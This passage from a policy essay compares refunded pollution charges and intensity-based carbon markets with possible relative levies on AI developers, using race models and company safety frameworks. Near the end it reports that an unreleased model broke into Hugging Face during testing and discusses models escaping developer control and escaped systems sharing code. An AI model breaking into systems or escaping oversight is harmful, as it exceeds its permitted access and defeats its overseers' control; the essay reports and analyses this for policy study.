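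This result relies on a model to estimate what people would have bought and driven without the scheme, so it is less direct than a measurement taken at a chimney. The scheme also paid out more than it took in. ICCT, a research organization that studies clean transport, roughly calculated that it lost an average of €300 million a year in its first three years. One reason was that carmakers took advantage of the steps between classes, where a slightly cleaner car could qualify for a much better payment.

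France was therefore subsidizing car buying as a whole. A feebate that broke even would probably have led to fewer extra sales, and the French government later adjusted the payments, which stabilized the balance. The French result is therefore weaker evidence against a levy whose payments always sum to zero, but it does show that a policy can lower the emissions rate almost exactly as intended without reducing total emissions.

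### Carbon markets without a cap

Some carbon markets also regulate emissions per unit of output without capping total emissions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls these markets intensity-based in its survey *Effective Carbon Rates 2025*. A firm receives free emission allowances equal to its production multiplied by a benchmark rate, and can sell any it doesn't need.

Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A power station that emits 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour and produces a million megawatt-hours receives 800,000 allowances, uses 700,000 and sells the rest. If it doubles production, it has twice as many to sell, even though its emissions rise from 700,000 to 1.4 million tonnes.

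| Scheme | What it did to the rate | What it did to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's refunded charge | The rate fell by 57% from 1992 to 2024 | No limit; the total rose and fell with output, and was 24% lower in 2024 than in 1997 |
| France's car feebate | Buyers shifted strongly toward cleaner classes | No limit; researchers estimate that emissions rose |
| China's national carbon market | Firms gain by beating a benchmark rate | No fixed limit; emissions can grow with production |

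China's national market is the largest intensity-based system and the main reason why such systems covered 70% of all emissions under carbon markets in 2023. Most carbon markets introduced since 2019, including those in Australia and Indonesia, are also intensity-based. According to the OECD, these systems are attractive because firms don't have to restrict production, which helps them compete. A government that wanted its AI industry to grow might prefer a levy on risk per unit of output for the same reason.

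China plans to limit total emissions eventually. In 2025 the OECD expected the national market to add non-binding targets for the total and then become a capped system by 2030. The city of Chongqing made the opposite change. Its pilot market had a cap from 2014 to 2020 and switched to an intensity-based system in 2021.

A limit on the pollution rate can still reduce total pollution if it tightens fast enough. Fischer describes how the United States phased lead out of gasoline in the 1980s. Refineries that used less lead than the standard allowed could sell credits to those that used more. The standard fell from 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline in 1982 to 0.10 grams in 1986, so sales of leaded gasoline would have had to grow elevenfold to offset the reduction.

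### The case for refunds when a tax is unpopular

So far the comparison has mostly been with a plain tax at the same rate, which a government may be unable to pass. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (2006), by Sterner and Höglund Isaksson, points out that a plain tax makes polluters pay both to reduce their emissions and for the emissions that remain. Refunding the money reduces their resistance to the charge, so a government can set it high enough to have a real effect.

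The table gives an invented example in which output would grow by 20% without any policy.

| Policy | Change in rate | Change in output | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | none | +20% | +20% |
| Low tax, no refund | −10% | +18% | +6% |
| High charge, refunded | −30% | +20% | −16% |
| High tax, no refund | −30% | +8% | −24% |

The high tax is best for the environment, but if only the first three policies are realistic options, the refunded charge is clearly the best of those.

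Sweden's experience partly supports this argument. Hagem and colleagues report that the refund split the industry lobby, because about half the firms gained from it, and that Sweden could later extend and raise the charge with little opposition. The gains have since become more concentrated. In 2024, 113 of the 415 units received money and the other 302 paid.

Sweden's refunded charge hasn't prepared the way for a full tax, though supporters might also hope for that effect. When Naturvårdsverket proposed the smaller refund, it still judged that few would accept a direct switch to a tax. Firms that receive a refund have a reason to defend it.

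### What would count as output in AI?

Sweden could base its refund on useful energy because the plants accepted it as a fair measure of output. AI has no agreed measure. A developer's output could mean the number of models it deploys, the computing power it uses, the tasks its systems complete, the capability it gains, or the speed of those gains.

A levy on each developer's whole risk, like the one in the A, B and C example, doesn't need such a unit and doesn't subsidize output. But it pays small laboratories for being small. The obvious remedy is to divide each developer's risk by its output, as the pollution schemes do, but who pays would then depend on the unit chosen to measure output.

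In an example with only A and C, A's systems complete 100 million tasks a day and C's complete 400 million. A's annual risk is 0.2% and C's is 0.6%, so C is three times as dangerous, but its risk per task is a quarter lower. A levy on risk per task would take money from A and give it to C. If C then doubled its tasks and cut its risk per task by 20%, its annual risk would rise to 0.96% and its rebate would grow. If the regulator instead charged for risk per model, and each developer had one model, C would pay A.

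AI risk may not grow in proportion to output either. Producing another megawatt-hour from a boiler usually burns more fuel and creates more pollution. But another million routine tasks by an existing AI system may add almost no risk of catastrophe, while one new system with a dangerous capability may add a great deal. A developer could therefore lower its risk per task without making anything safer, by taking on more harmless work.

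The speed of growth is another difference. Sweden's 57% cut in the rate took 32 years and could offset growth in output to about 2.3 times its original level. If an AI developer's output doubled every year and its risk did grow in proportion, growth would cancel out a cut of that size in about 15 months.

Some of Sweden's practical rules might still be useful. Plants normally report measured emissions, but a plant that breaks the monitoring rules has to report a higher, calculated figure. Naturvårdsverket found that 19 plants had failed to follow all the rules in 2024. An AI assessor could similarly assume high risk for any developer that didn't provide enough evidence, which would give developers a reason to give assessors access.

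## Can a relative levy slow a race?

AI developers may gain a great deal from being first with a more capable system, whereas Swedish power stations gain little from producing energy a month before their rivals. A levy on AI developers therefore has to work against a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early formal model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know more about one another.

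In that model, each team decides only once. Several models from 2026 follow a race over time, and one estimates how much of the danger comes from competition.

### Why labs race in Gan's model

The three labs in Gan's model each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The race ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that put half their computing power into capability research finish in 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% delays them by only about four months, partly because their computing power doubles every six months regardless of that share.

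Having a powerful system in use adds some hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds more with each step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both hazards. A year of it at the standard rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay exposes the labs to each system for more months, but it also means they reach each stage knowing more about safety. In Gan's main example, the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

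Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole race and calls the sum cumulative hazard. The value of a month, V, is how much that sum falls if every lab delays by one more month. A value of 8.3% means the sum falls by 0.083, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Labs also compete for a commercial prize that goes to only one of them. A lead improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. With Gan's numbers, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

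| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | Depends on the labs' speed |
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much a lab loses by waiting a month for its payoff | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the labs will own at the end | 0.5 |

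Suppose one lab speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Total cumulative hazard rises by only V/N, because the other labs haven't changed their speed. The lab gains r from getting its payoff sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, which together come to 2.75% of what it expects to own at the end. It keeps speeding up until the added hazard equals the gain:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

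V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, so a racing lab will accept a month's delay only if a month is worth at least that much.

A common rule sets the same research share for every lab. Nobody gets ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed, and all the labs' hazards rise or fall together. The share that is best for the labs as a group satisfies a much simpler condition:

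V = r

The labs then accept any delay worth at least 0.25% a month. Gan also works out what happens when the labs have only one of the two reasons to race.

| Case | V at which labs stop speeding up | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts the harm to the other two | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
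| No contest, but each lab counts only its own losses | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, the race takes 69 months instead of 18. Ending the contest would by itself remove 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule. But if the labs already took into account the harm they do to one another, ending the contest would remove only the remaining 27 points.

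**These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.** The 75% is an assumption, and Gan chose κ to make racing labs spend half their computing power on research rather than estimating it from market data. The model shows that if labs are moving this fast despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to one another's losses can't fully explain it. But because its inputs are assumed, it doesn't prove that competition drives the race.

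The contest explains less of a lab's behavior when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and a lab needs a much weaker push from the contest to spend half its computing power on research. If racing carries a probability below about 12%, the lab needs no push. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't cover this scenario.

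### More safety effort, but a faster race

A government could use a relative levy to reward developers for spending a larger share of their computing power on safety than their rivals do. If every lab responded by raising its share from 5% to 25%, none would pay or receive anything, but each would be doing five times as much safety work. Gan's model shows how this would affect the race.

| Safety share at every lab | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
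|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The extra safety work helps, and the fall of 21 percentage points is large. But the labs respond by racing faster, because delay now protects them less. At a safety share of 25%, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Gan also tests making safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, and finds that faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. He applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

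The model probably exaggerates this response in one way. Real developers need revenue from customers, but the model's labs earn none during the race, so they lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers.

### A levy on lead time

A relative levy could instead charge labs for their lead. Each lab would pay for every month it finished ahead of its rivals' average date, and the money would go to labs that finished behind. The fees and refunds would sum to zero, as in the levy against the peer average.

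The calculation that follows isn't Gan's. It adds a levy to his racing condition. A lab's stake is what it expects to own at the end if there is no catastrophe, including its chance of winning the prize. If the levy takes a fraction f of that stake for each month of lead, finishing a month earlier is worth f less to the lab, and the racing condition becomes

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π − Nf

| Charge per month of lead, as a share of the stake | V at which labs stop speeding up | Probability of catastrophe |
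|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 75% |
| About 1.83% | 2.75% | 33% |
| 2.5% | 0.75% | 12% |
| About 2.67% | 0.25% | 6% |

A 2.5% charge cancels the expected prize from a small lead, leaving the labs in the no-contest case. The extra 0.17 points make each lab act as if it counted the other two labs' losses. In every row, all three labs finish together, so none of them pays. In theory, then, a levy can slow the race as much as a common rule does without raising any money.

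A relative levy can slow a race because one lab's gain from getting ahead is a loss to the others, and the levy reverses that transfer. The rate depends on the number of labs, the discount rate and the commercial value of a lead, so a regulator wouldn't need to know the probability of catastrophe to set it. With the gain from getting ahead removed, the labs' own fear of catastrophe would lead them to slow down, so the levy would do much less if they underestimated the danger.

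The levy's rate still has to be about right. A regulator that set it a third too low would leave a risk of more than 33%. Nobody has measured the value of a lead. In Gan's 25% scenario, the contest is much weaker, and a charge of about 0.3% a month would cancel it.

The rates in the table also hold only when the labs are almost level. Finishing a year ahead raises a lab's expected stake by about 33%, but a flat charge of 2.5% a month takes only 30%, so a lab could still gain from a big enough jump ahead. A flat refund for falling behind would be even worse, because a lab that finished four years late would collect 120% of a normal stake, although its chance at the prize was worth only 50%. With a flat rate, labs would do better by pulling far ahead or falling far behind than by staying level, and the race wouldn't settle at the risks in the table.

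The levy would instead have to depend on each lab's odds of winning. It would charge a lab exactly the expected gain from its lead and refund exactly the expected loss from falling behind. That reproduces Gan's no-contest case for leads of any size. Adding a flat charge of 0.17% a month gives the common-rule condition.

Gan's equation also covers a levy on relative risk, which charges each lab for the hazard it adds above its rivals' average. A charge of 2% of a lab's stake per percentage point of cumulative hazard makes the labs account for the harm to one another and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 33%. Lowering it to 6% requires a charge of 32% of the stake per point. That rate would be correct if the harm to everyone else from a catastrophe were about 32 times one lab's stake, which is plausible for the worst outcomes. A levy on relative risk could therefore also slow the race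 a great deal, but the regulator would have to measure risk and set a very high rate. The levy's target and rate matter more here than whether it is relative.

Even the common rule isn't best for the public, because Gan's version maximizes the labs' own payoffs and doesn't count losses to anyone else. A government that counted those losses would probably want an even slower race.

A levy on lead time would also be hard to run. The regulator would need to know when each lab reached a given level of capability, and labs could hide their progress or dispute how that level is defined. The payment would come due only after the race, when the leader might be too powerful to tax. Because the levy would reward slowness rather than safety, a careless developer that was behind would collect money from a careful one that was ahead.

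The calculation also assumes that no new labs enter, although a refund for being behind could attract developers with no chance of winning. Under Gan's main assumptions, the risk from racing is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. They explain that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

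Gan describes another way to end the contest, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and the labs would slow to the common-rule pace without any levy. But in practice publication would be delayed, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### Does a worse catastrophe make labs more careful?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger might not slow AI companies down at all. In Tan's model, two players, such as the United States and China, each decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy wins everything if the system is safe. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe.

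Write q for the probability that the system is safe, W for the value of winning, D for the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I for the cost of deployment. The two payoffs are then

first to deploy = qW − (1 − q)D − I

waits while the rival deploys = −(1 − q)D

The catastrophe term appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The player does better by deploying first whenever qW is greater than I, whatever the size of D.

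The table uses invented numbers, with a 50% chance of safety, a prize of $10 trillion and a deployment cost of $0.1 trillion.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | First to deploy | Waits while the rival deploys | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | −$5.1 trillion | −$10 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| $40 trillion | −$15.1 trillion | −$20 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

Both players would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then lose nothing. But each prefers deploying to waiting for the other to deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and shows that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

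A levy charged only to whoever deploys would not cancel in this way. Tan's remedies are liability for the deployer and a shared prize, and the shared prize resembles the levy on lead time.

In the model, rewarding the safer developer may also be dangerous. A player that believes its system is safer than its rival's sees an added benefit in going first, equal to the catastrophe cost, D, times the difference in the probability of safety. If D is $20 trillion and the difference is 10 percentage points, the added benefit is $2 trillion. So the players most worried about catastrophe and most confident in their own precautions have the strongest reason to race. A government that published a safety ranking of developers could strengthen the top-ranked developer's belief that it ought to win.

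Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms earn profits throughout the race and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

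A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and falls at a rate β as its rival's rises. Two cutoffs then determine what happens to firms that start level:

- If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms won't keep to the safe pace together.
- If it lies between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or keeping to the safe pace can be stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing no longer is, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never did.

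The lower cutoff reflects what the firms gain if both race, and the upper cutoff reflects what a firm gives up if it slows down alone. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer the slower pace. But a firm with a small lead wouldn't slow down against a rival that kept racing, because it would lose about 1.5% of its expected profits.

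A levy on the lead could change that balance. It would cut the leader's profit by a rate c for each unit of lead and raise the follower's by the same rate. This extension isn't in the paper, but it fits the same equations because it lowers both α and β by c. The upper cutoff becomes (1 − g)(α − c), and any c above 0.2 would bring it below 0.9 and make racing unstable. The lower cutoff doesn't move, because α − β stays the same. The levy would therefore help firms that were afraid to slow down alone, but it wouldn't help the public if both firms preferred to race. In that case, a government would need a stronger measure than a levy that only weakened the rivalry.

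Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree mainly about what happens when one side holds back.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | When to deploy, once | How fast to develop, at every moment | One constant share for research |
| If one side holds back | The rival deploys with the same chance of disaster | The rival may catch up and then slow down too | The others keep racing, though they may slow somewhat |
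| Effect of greater danger | None on the choice between going first and waiting | Makes a safe pace easier to sustain | Makes each month of delay more valuable |

In Tan's model, waiting protects nobody, and no one can change course later. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader's restraint lowers the danger at once, and the firms can respond to each other later. Gan's model falls between the two. If one lab cuts its research share to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and total risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the same cut would achieve if all three labs had to make it.

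Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions look closer to the present, when developers release a series of systems and can adjust between releases. Tan's assumptions would fit better if one system could permanently decide the race. The same companies might move from the first situation to the second as their systems improve.

Tan also discusses a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint does become stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. They model players who are still deciding whether to race, while Tan starts with a race already underway. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that can't restart once they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they can't observe each other well, each may hold out in the hope that the other gives up first.

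Observation also matters in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until deployment can build a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, firms can sustain the safe pace only when that delay is short enough. In the early result from *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information made the race more dangerous. A likely reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to match a rival's restraint. A regulator would need the same information to levy a charge on lead time, and collecting it might help the firms slow down even before anyone was charged.

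The models also differ on whether progress in safety slows the race. In Gan's main example, labs go faster when safety research is more effective. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favors restraint, because firms that keep to the safe pace then give up less growth. A levy that rewards safety work could therefore work much better than Gan's figures suggest if firms can watch and respond to one another.

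### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won 100 units of experimental money.

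Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. A winner that had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The rival's behavior predicted choices better. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe.

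Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this pattern was less consistent and wasn't statistically significant in one version of the analysis. The researchers looked at rivals' moves and race position only after their original predictions had failed, so both findings need another test.

A levy that pays developers for being behind might slow a race, because losing ground would hurt them less. It might also keep one company's risky decision from leading others to take similar risks. A levy that rewards only safety scores would leave a lagging developer with the same reason to catch up.

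The experiment is weaker evidence about shared catastrophe, because a player's unsafe choices put only their own winnings at risk, whereas in the three models a disaster at one company harms everyone. The researchers also didn't include a group without a rival, so it is unclear how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Unsafe development paid more in every round, even before anyone won the prize, which may also have encouraged risk-taking.

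### When the reward makes a developer faster

A relative levy gives the safer developer money, which it can spend on safety or speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a similar problem with subsidized computing power. In its model, developers buy computing power at a given price and divide it between safety and performance, and the subsidy applies to both uses.

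A small subsidy for one developer can make a disaster more likely. The developer that gets it may use much of the extra computing power to improve performance, and its competitor may reduce its safety effort to keep up. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Once the competitor has almost no chance of winning, the favored developer no longer needs to worry about speed and can choose a high level of safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as the government wants.

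That result depends on a prize of fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it wouldn't strictly hold if a developer also valued better performance for its own sake, as most companies surely do. The result also involves choosing a winner, which is very different from a levy that makes several developers compete to be safer.

Making computing power cheaper for everyone can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve. Suppose that both safety and performance grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Cheaper computing power for identical developers then makes a disaster more likely if a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by more than 1%, and less likely if it lowers safety by less than 1%. The researchers found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many cases, but did not prove them in general.

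Competition also explains why subsidizing the more careful developer isn't always best. The subsidy can push the less careful developer to take more risks. If the less careful developer has a secure lead instead, it has less need to rush, and its careful rival still keeps its standards up.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, careful developers can give up some of their own speed to slow down a careless rival or help a careful one move faster. Punishment can hold back innovation that is worth its risk. Rewards avoid this and, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe.

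Han and colleagues treat skipped precautions as the source of risk, so a developer that takes precautions can go faster without adding risk. Gan thinks speed itself adds to the danger, because faster labs reach each new stage with less safety knowledge. If he is right, a reward that makes the careful developer faster cancels some of the safety it was meant to add.

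## What happens when AI companies judge their risk against their rivals'?

No relative levy on AI exists yet, but some developers already compare themselves with rivals when deciding how much protection to provide. Their safety frameworks list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a system that has them. Some frameworks let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar system with weaker ones.

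Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found this kind of reasoning in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that AI organizations had published by October 2025. They did the review for GovAI, a nonprofit research group in London. The table describes the frameworks as they stood then, and some companies have since changed theirs.

| Company | How rivals' models entered the framework in October 2025 |
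|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case, under three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | It might accept weaker security if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
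| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

The six cases vary in clarity. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly allowed themselves to relax safeguards, while Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include rivals' models. Google DeepMind included one such line in February 2025, saying that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, but removed it that September.

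OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most detailed clause, which covers the case where another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change and the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence of this.

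In ordinary decisions, OpenAI's internal advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' systems when they judge whether a system's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. According to Williams and colleagues, a broader clause replaced this in October 2024. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards after a rival's lapse "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

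### What the companies have changed since

That clause was an exception to a strict rule. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version in February. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and contains neither the strict rule nor the exception. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

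Anthropic promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain at least its current safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced capabilities, a comparison with rivals can help justify going ahead. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and argues that its own systems add relatively little, it has to report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

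Anthropic also lists cases in which a comparison with rivals would make it more careful. These mostly concern systems that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a system, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system, or close to one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
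- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment no longer applies if there is even one close rival, and the second lapses if any rival is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision open.

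GovAI's researchers, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Breaking a promise does harm even if the promise had become impractical, because people will have less reason to rely on the next one.

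OpenAI's wording may change too. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said the framework no longer fit the systems it was building, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had found that its then-unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version.

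After these events, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, so a company with a clause about rivals may still slow down alone, at least briefly. Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard." Under the April 2025 text, what counts as sufficient can depend on rivals, so this limit may not be absolute.

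### The case for following a rival

Suppose C releases a model that anyone can download and that gives a terrorist all the help they need to make a biological weapon. If A's equally capable model refuses to help, the terrorist can use C's instead. A's safeguard then protects almost nobody, and A could spend the money on something more useful. Security against theft likewise protects little, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison with open models for security, but is less clear about other safeguards.

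Strict safeguards can also put a company at a disadvantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A rival without it could use that computing power for research or customers. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

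Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may have to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development. That November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

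One lab may still reduce total risk by slowing down alone. This happened in Gan's model, even though the other labs kept racing.

In the example of A, B and C, the companies are in effect arguing that their risks overlap. If every catastrophe that A or B could cause would happen through C anyway, total risk is C's 0.6%, and A could let its own risk rise from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing the total. If the risks are independent, the same increase raises total risk from about 1.2% to about 1.5%.

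### Which risks overlap?

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which matching a rival's weaker safeguards would add no misuse risk, assuming the two models are equally capable. Bad actors must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

The researchers consider the first two questionable. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. All of them use A's popular chatbot, but only 30 know that C's model would help them. If A drops its safeguard, the number with a model that will help them rises from 30 to 100. Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but running a downloaded model can take equipment and skills that a chatbot doesn't require.

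They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and another at solving problems in the laboratory. Someone with unrestricted access to both could do more harm than with either alone.

The argument is weaker for accidents, which tend to increase with the number of people exposed. If A stops protecting its users from dangerous medical advice, more people face that danger, and C's users are no safer than before. Most such accidents are far from catastrophic, but they show why a company's carelessness can still add harm when a rival is already careless.

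The risks of losing control of a model overlap even less between companies. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second model with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behavior, which could make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate risks. The model that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, and weaker safeguards at another company would not have made that less likely.

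Even when the argument is sound, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would make little difference to total risk. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model required them. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

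A rival's safeguards are harder to judge, since companies keep some of them secret and a model's behavior doesn't reveal them all. Suppose two developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, but each estimates that the other blocks only 97%. Both relax to 98%, each believing it is still stricter. Each then estimates the other at 96% and relaxes to 97%. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival wouldn't stop this decline, because both developers would think they were meeting it. They might stop the decline by sharing enough evidence to correct each other's estimates.

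### Sudden and gradual erosion

Even accurate comparisons could lower safety standards. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company drops a safeguard and others quickly follow to stay competitive, so that the least careful company sets the standard for the industry.

| | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | about 1.2% |
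| C relaxes alone | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | about 1.6% |
| A and B follow, but stay safer than C | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | about 2.8% |

In this example, A and B together add about three times as much risk by following as C did by going first. Both can still truthfully claim to be safer than C. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such a large step, provided the company estimates the step's effect correctly.

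Standards can also decline through many small steps. Each company may reasonably judge that its own change adds little risk, even though the changes together add a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this problem, which it calls "risk creep." It is harder to prevent than a sudden drop because a rule that forbids only meaningful increases in risk allows each small step.

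So far these are predictions about how companies might behave. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others press ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen."

### Before AI or after it

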